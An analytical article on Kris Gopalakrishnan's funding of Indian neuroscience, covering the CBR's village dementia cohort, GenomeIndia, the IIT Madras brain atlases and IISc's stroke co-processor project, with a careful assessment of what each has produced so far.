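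Other donors' gifts have challenged the broad claim. In 2022 two couples, Susmita and Subroto Bagchi and Radha and N. S. Parthasarathy, gave IISc ₹425 crore for a medical school and hospital, well above Gopalakrishnan's ₹255 crore. But part of that money is for treating patients, and it came from four people. A year later, his second commitment to the CBR exceeded their gift. In brain science, Rohini Nilekani's foundation granted ₹100 crore to two institutes for a Centre for Brain and Mind, according to Bureaucrats India's *Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies grants Rs 100 crore to NIMHANS and NCBS*.

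So the claim is plausible in rupees, especially if both of his commitments are included. "In India's history" is harder to defend, because a rupee once bought far more. The industrialist Jamsetji Tata endowed IISc itself, and his gift may have been worth as much in its day. Bridgespan's narrower claim seems to hold when compared with the Nilekani grant.

### An institute and visiting professors

Gopalakrishnan told Pulakkat about two ways of giving. He called the CBR "top-down", meaning that the Trust pays for an institute and asks it to pursue a large goal. When the centre was starting, he asked its scientists why they did not take on Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and dementia.

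Each chair goes to a leading scientist, usually from abroad, who builds a team in India, spends two months a year there and works with the team remotely for the other ten. The first holder at IIT Madras was Partha Mitra of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. IISc's current holders include Rajesh Rao of the University of Washington, who works on connecting brains to computers.

This is a cheap way to get expertise that India could not easily hire full-time. If a ₹10 crore endowment earns 7%, it yields ₹70 lakh a year, which would cover little of the cost of a laboratory in the US. The drawback is that students see their professor in person for only two months a year, and the pandemic stopped those visits for a time. The chairs can also lead to larger projects. Rao published a paper on "neural co-processors" in 2019, and IISc's co-processor project takes its name from it, according to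 IISc's *Pratiksha Trust Initiative on Brain, Computation, and Data Science Annual Report 2025* (2025). IISc ran a pilot from October 2022 before signing the larger agreement with the Trust in March 2026.

The Trust also supports young faculty at IISc. A Pratiksha Trust Young Investigator receives a research grant of ₹3 lakh a year and ₹25,000 a month on top of their salary, both for two years, for a total of ₹12 lakh. Up to five people can hold the award at once, so the scheme costs at most ₹30 lakh a year, less than 1% of what the Trust now gives the CBR.

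### Large programmes or small grants

He thinks Indian research is too fragmented. He found that a typical project was a professor with a couple of PhD students and a small budget, where "they publish a paper, everybody is happy, and things go on". He believes that large programmes with ambitious goals attract more people and money and are more likely to get results, including smaller ones along the way. His idea of "large" is fairly modest. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that 50 people working on one area is a decent number, and the CBR had just over 50 researchers and PhD students by 2023.

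He is right about cohort studies, which follow the same people for years to see who develops a disease and what preceded it. The CBR plans to follow 10,000 people in rural Karnataka for about 20 years. Government grants, which pay for most Indian research, typically last three to five years, according to Bridgespan. A professor with two students could not run such a study on a series of these grants, because one rejected renewal could end it.

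Small grants are easier to justify when nobody knows which approach will work. A funder can back dozens of ideas for the price of one large programme and lose little on each failure. Researchers choose their own questions and can quickly drop a bad one. A large programme has to choose its goal and leaders early, and many people's salaries then depend on keeping to the plan.

Europe's Human Brain Project is a warning here. It began in 2013 with the aim of simulating a whole human brain on a computer. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists protested against its narrow aims and its management. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, and it produced useful software and brain maps but no whole-brain simulation. Gopalakrishnan's hope for new kinds of computing seems closer to that project than to a cohort study, because nobody yet knows which features of the brain are worth copying.

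His own small awards support the point. Former Young Investigators lead three of the six teams in the co-processor project: Sridharan Devarajan, Chetan Singh Thakur and Sreetosh Goswami. They might well have succeeded without the money, since IISc gives the award to people who are already doing well. But ₹12 lakh is very little to spend on finding and encouraging people who can lead a larger programme, and the Trust could afford many more such awards.

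### The donor's role at the CBR

The CBR is a registered society with a governing board of 11. The director of IISc chairs the board. The Pratiksha Trust nominates four members and IISc's Council nominates five. The CBR's director is member secretary. The same rules applied in 2018–19.

In March 2026 the board included Kris and Sudha Gopalakrishnan and two other Infosys founders, Dinesh Krishnaswamy and S. D. Shibulal. These four are presumably the Trust's nominees, since all the other listed members work at IISc or the CBR. The Trust also has one of the six places on the finance committee, which reviews the centre's accounts every three months and makes recommendations to the board. Gopalakrishnan is not a member of the international board of scientists that advises on the research, though he attended its meeting in Boston in May 2019.

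He has a second connection through IISc's Council, which he has chaired and which nominates five of the board's members. IISc's *List of Members on the Council* for 2026–2029 puts him first, as one of three Indian government nominees, but does not identify a chair.

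## What has the research he funds produced?

The research has so far produced data, papers and reference tools that other scientists can use. It doesn't appear to have led to any treatment, diagnostic test or computing product on the market. The largest programme, a study of ageing villagers, will probably take most of another decade to answer its main question.

### A cohort of 10,000 villagers

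The CBR studies why some people's memory and thinking decline with age while other people stay sharp, and whether the reasons in rural India differ from those in Western countries. Its main project on these questions is SANSCOG, a cohort study in the villages of Srinivaspura, a sub-district of Kolar about 100 km from Bengaluru. The CBR pays for it, so most of the money ultimately comes from the Pratiksha Trust.

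A cohort study loses much of its value if participants move away. An earlier Tata-funded study in Bengaluru and Hyderabad had this problem, according to FactorDaily's *India's big data hunt for cures to its mental, ageing related diseases*. Families in Srinivaspura mostly work in mango orchards and stay where they are. But one settled farming district can't represent all of rural India.

Participants are at least 45 years old and have no diagnosis of dementia or milder cognitive impairment when they join. Centre for Brain Research's *What is this study?* describes three visits:

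1. A field worker comes to the participant's home, records their background and asks for written consent.
2. At an office in Srinivaspura or in a mobile unit, staff examine the participant and test abilities such as memory and attention.
3. Some participants travel to Bengaluru for an MRI scan of the brain.

The team also takes blood at village camps for chemical and genetic tests. It plans to follow every participant for at least ten years. Field workers phone or visit at least twice a year to keep in touch, but the full tests are much less frequent.

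By 31 March 2024 the team had done 8,561 first assessments and 2,182 repeats, according to the Centre for Brain Research's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2025). At about 2,500 new people a year, it would have reached 10,000 around the end of 2024. With recruitment over, the same staff could do about 3,300 repeat assessments a year and see each person roughly every three years. MRI capacity is more limited. The team did 812 scans in 2023–24, and at that rate scanning 10,000 people once would take about 12 years.

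The repeat assessments matter most, because a single assessment can show that two people differ but not which of them is getting worse. Studies of decline are still fairly small. *Association between serum lipid dysregulation, management, and cognitive decline* (Chatterjee, Sundarakumar and Issac, 2025) used repeat tests of 766 villagers to examine whether blood fats are related to the speed of decline. In July 2025, Newslaundry's *India's dementia emergency* still called the cohort's findings preliminary.

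### Genes, blood fats and cooking smoke

One of the larger published studies, *Genome‐wide study links cardiometabolic factors to cognition* (Chakraborty, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), looked for genes that affect thinking and metabolic health. The team analysed the DNA of 5,111 SANSCOG participants. Their average age was 59, and 42% were illiterate. The team tested millions of genetic variants against 20 measures of cognition and 10 of metabolic health, such as cholesterol and blood sugar.

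The study found one new region of the genome associated with an aspect of cognition, how well people recognise names. Each copy of the variant is associated with a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations in the score, so the variant accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. The result passed the usual threshold for a search of the whole genome but missed the stricter one used because the study tested 30 traits. The association would have to appear in another group of people before anyone should rely on it.

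The study's evidence on cause and effect is potentially more useful. Villagers with unhealthy blood fats might do worse on cognitive tests because the fats damage the brain, or because poverty causes both. Genes can help separate these explanations because each parent passes on one of two variants at random, before poverty or diet can have any effect. Chakraborty and colleagues found that variants associated with poorer metabolic health were also associated with lower cognitive scores, which suggests that metabolic problems are part of the cause.

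This reasoning works only if the variants affect the brain solely through the metabolic trait. That is hard to guarantee here, because some of the variants lie in a gene cluster that influences several blood fats at once. But if the finding holds up, it is good news, since doctors can already treat high cholesterol and diabetes.

Mitra, Sagiraju and colleagues (2025) studied exposure to smoke from cooking fires. They used first assessments of 4,145 participants and estimated exposure from the fuel each household cooked with. About 1,000 of the participants had MRI scans, Medical Dialogues reported. People exposed to smoke from fuels such as wood and dung did worse on cognitive tests, and exposed women also showed differences in brain structure.

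The evidence does not establish South First's claim that the smoke "is harming the brains" of older villagers. The study measured fuel use, test scores and brains only once, and families that cook with wood tend to be poorer and less educated, which also lowers scores. Statistical adjustments may not fully remove that effect. Mitra and colleagues wrote more cautiously that women "could have greater vulnerability". The repeat assessments should provide a better test, because the CBR can check whether women who switch to gas decline more slowly than those who keep using wood.

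The CBR also follows about 1,000 middle-class people in Bengaluru. It says the Tata Education Trust has approved ₹37 crore for this urban study. In an early comparison, the centre's *CBR-SANSCOG & CBR-TLSA* reported no significant difference between the villages and the city in the overall share of people with dementia. The share was higher among women than men in the villages, but higher among men in the city.

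This reversal could be a clue to causes, but it could also come from how people were recruited. The rural team recruits area by area, while the urban study enrols whoever is convenient, according to the Centre for Brain Research's *CBR Annual Report 2021-22* (2024). If worried men volunteer more readily than worried women in Bengaluru, the urban figures would show more dementia in men even if the city had no such difference.

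### Ten thousand genomes

GenomeIndia set out to catalogue the genetic variants that Indians carry by sequencing the whole genomes of about 10,000 people from many populations. Many Indian communities have married among themselves for centuries, so a variant that is rare in the country as a whole can be common in one of them.

The project's overview in *Nature Genetics* in April 2025 reported about 180 million genetic variants in 9,772 people from more than 80 populations. It is mainly a catalogue of these variants, most of which probably have no effect on health. Finding the ones that do will require medical records or studies of patients.

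Doctors need Indian data because rarity is one of their main clues to whether a variant causes disease. A variant that is rare in a mostly European database may be common in healthy people in Tamil Nadu, in which case it is unlikely to cause a severe childhood illness.

Sequencing every villager in the SANSCOG gene study would have been expensive, so the team used a chip that reads about 890,000 positions in the genome. It then estimated the rest by matching each villager's DNA with stretches of fully sequenced genomes from other people. Chakraborty and colleagues built a reference set of genomes from 1,297 people with South Asian ancestry, 696 of them from the CBR's urban cohort. This set gave more accurate estimates than two much larger international sets and left the team with 16.9 million usable positions. GenomeIndia's data, which this study did not use, could improve the estimates further,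 especially for rare variants.

The government paid for GenomeIndia through its Department of Biotechnology, which approved a grant of ₹56.5 crore to the Centre for Brain Research (CBR) for the project, according to the centre's *CBR Annual Report* (2025). The CBR led the 20 participating institutions. Gopalakrishnan contributed indirectly by funding an institute that was able to take on the project.

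### From a donated brain to a digital atlas

Mohanasankar Sivaprakasam, who heads the Sudha Gopalakrishnan Brain Centre at IIT Madras, told ThePrint's *Neuroscience is having its India moment. An IIT Kanpur engineer pioneered it* (2026) that the scale of mapping human brains cell by cell made the task essentially an engineering problem. The process works roughly like this:

1. **Preserving.** After a donor's death, the team treats the brain with chemicals that stop decay, then freezes it so that it is firm enough to cut.
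2. **Slicing.** A machine cuts the frozen brain into slices a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, and technicians mount them on glass.
3. **Staining.** Unstained slices are almost transparent. A Nissl stain colours the bodies of nerve cells, while an immunostain uses antibodies that stick to one particular protein and so picks out certain types of cell.
4. **Imaging.** A scanner photographs each slice through a microscope, in enough detail to show single cells.
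5. **Reconstruction.** Software lines up the images, corrects for slices that stretched or tore, and stacks them into a three-dimensional model. Anatomists then outline and name the regions.

The centre's first major atlas, DHARANI, covers the brain before birth. The journal paper *DHARANI* (2025) describes 5,132 slices from five fetal brains at 14 to 24 weeks of pregnancy. The atlas marks more than 500 regions, South First reported. Anyone can download and reuse the data, which consist of more than 650,000 images according to the Sudha Gopalakrishnan Brain Centre's *DHARANI Developing Human-Brain Atlas*. The office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser supported the work, and the chip company NVIDIA helped process the images, according to Medical Dialogues.

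The journal's editor, Suzana Herculano-Houzel, called DHARANI the largest public digital dataset of the human fetal brain and said it cost less than a tenth of the initial funding for the Allen Brain Atlas, a well-known American project. The two projects mapped different things, so comparing their costs reveals little about efficiency, and editors tend to think well of papers they accept. But a free dataset of this size is a substantial result for a centre that opened in 2022.

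ANCHOR, a map of the brainstem, followed in June 2026. The brainstem controls breathing and heart rate, and IIT Madras describes ANCHOR as the world's most detailed 3D atlas of it, The Week (2026) reported. The atlas covers more than 200 fibre tracts (bundles of nerve fibres) and nuclei (clusters of nerve cells). The team used eight immunostains across 500 slices, according to *IIT Madras Unveils World's Most Detailed 3D Brainstem Atlas* (2026).

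A neurologist or surgeon can use ANCHOR now as a very detailed textbook. It cannot by itself show where a small nucleus lies in a particular patient, because people's brains differ and an ordinary MRI scan shows detail only down to about a millimetre. Before the atlas could guide a patient's care, software would have to fit it to the patient's scan, and a trial would have to show that this led to safer surgery or a better diagnosis.

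The larger medical benefits are still hopes. Researchers told ThePrint that ANCHOR could help doctors deliver drugs more precisely, and IIT Madras expects DHARANI to improve fetal scans and the early diagnosis of developmental disorders. But doctors need to know how much normal brains vary to recognise an abnormal one, and DHARANI's five brains, spread over ten weeks of rapid growth, can't show that. Imaging more brains would help considerably, and the centre plans to image more than 100 whole brains across the human lifespan, according to *IIT Madras Unveils World's Most Detailed 3D Atlas of Human Brainstem* (2026).

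### The brain co-processor

IISc's project is much further from a result. Its target patients have had a stroke in the middle cerebral artery, probably the most common kind, which often weakens one side of the body and makes it hard to reach for an object and grasp it. The device would work in a loop:

1. **Decode.** Electrodes on the scalp or in the brain record activity, and software works out what the person is paying attention to or trying to do.
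2. **Process.** An AI program calculates a signal to make up for what the damaged part of the brain no longer does.
3. **Return.** The device stimulates the brain, or gives the person sights, sounds or touch that help them adjust their own brain activity.

The researchers hope that repeating this loop will strengthen the surviving connections, so that the brain partly repairs itself.

itihaasa Research and Digital's *Brain Co-Processors* (2026), from a non-profit that Gopalakrishnan founded and chairs, sets out a ten-year plan. In years 1–5 the team would build a version that needs no surgery. It would read brain activity with an EEG cap and send weak currents through the scalp, and a first small study in stroke patients would come in year 5. The team would test electrodes in rodents and monkeys in parallel. In years 6–10 it would develop an implant for people with more severe, long-lasting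 disabilities. If year 1 began with the agreement of March 2026, the first patient results would arrive around 2031 and a finished implant around 2036.

The pilot, which began in October 2022, has mainly helped the researchers decide what to build. They started with five separate teams working on vision, attention, decisions, movement and chips. According to itihaasa Research and Digital's *Brain Co-Processors* (2024), they chose stroke because it can damage all four abilities, which gave every team a part in the same medical problem. Their review of earlier devices found that nearly all aimed to restore movement, so they saw an opportunity in attention and decision-making.

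The pilot's most tangible result is an L-shaped implant that lies on the surface of the brain. IISc's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) lists a paper on using it to record from healthy rats and rats with a version of Parkinson's disease, as well as an Indian patent granted in October 2025. Recording is only the first step of the loop, and none of the rats had had a stroke. The pilot does not appear to have reported results from stroke patients.

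The stated goal has also changed. In the 2024 account, the opportunity was in cognitive rehabilitation other than movement, but the 2026 plan is to restore reaching and grasping. This is probably an improvement, since reaching is easy to measure and patients care about it. But it brings the project closer to work that others began earlier. A team at the University of Washington is already running a trial of an implant for recovery after stroke, and IISc plans to collaborate with three of its members. IISc's main advantages may be lower costs and its attention to the whole process of seeing, deciding and moving.

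At a workshop in December 2025, Barbara Shinn-Cunningham, one of IISc's visiting chair professors, said that the project's success should not depend solely on completing milestones. She wants the team to absorb failures and learn from them. That is sensible for basic science, but if the team misses its milestones, the Trust will need another way to tell a useful failure from a project it should stop funding.

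### Can data collection outrun theory?

All four programmes collect a great deal of data, and some neuroscientists worry about this approach. Abhishek Banerjee, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told ThePrint that younger researchers are increasingly "obsessed with what we can see or measure" and spend too little time on theories of how memories form or cognition works. He was talking about the whole field, not Gopalakrishnan's programmes, and he also said that large datasets are already transforming neuroscience.

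Large datasets can reveal effects that small studies miss. The name-recognition variant accounts for so little of the variation that a study of 500 people would almost certainly not have found it. Large datasets also preserve information that nobody can collect later. If scientists discover a new warning sign of dementia in 2035, the CBR may be able to look for it in blood that villagers gave in 2020, provided it has stored the samples well.

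Banerjee's warning therefore applies to some of these projects more than others. SANSCOG can identify useful risk factors without a theory of memory, much as doctors linked smoking to lung cancer before they understood how smoke damages DNA. GenomeIndia and the atlases are reference works, and other people can supply the theories. The warning applies most to the co-processor, because its designers have to know what signal a healthy brain would have sent, and they will not necessarily learn that from more recordings. Sridharan Devarajan, one of the project's lead researchers, argued in the 2024 account that the brain can adapt even to noisy signals. That would make the problem easier, and the patient studies will show whether he is right.

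### The nearest thing to a product

The CBR is trying to use its data to predict dementia. In April 2026 it launched a six-month contest offering ₹2 crore for AI models that detect early decline, according to ThePrint's *IISc Bengaluru's new AI contest* (2026). Even a good model would need testing on people outside the original data before doctors could use it.

In computing, the most striking result comes from Sreetosh Goswami, who held one of the Trust's small Young Investigator awards from 2021 to 2023. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, his group described a molecular device that can hold more than 16,000 distinct levels, compared with two for an ordinary digital switch. Such devices could do some AI calculations with much less energy. The co-processor team plans to build them into a chip, but has not yet produced one for sale.

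The first product may well be something simpler than the co-processor. Surgeons already put electrodes into the brains of some epilepsy patients to find where seizures start, and Devarajan said these implants are expensive. The co-processor team is developing cheaper Indian versions for its own recordings, which hospitals could use even if the co-processor never works. At the December workshop, Gopalakrishnan urged the team to design the co-processor's parts so that they could lead to separate products along the way.
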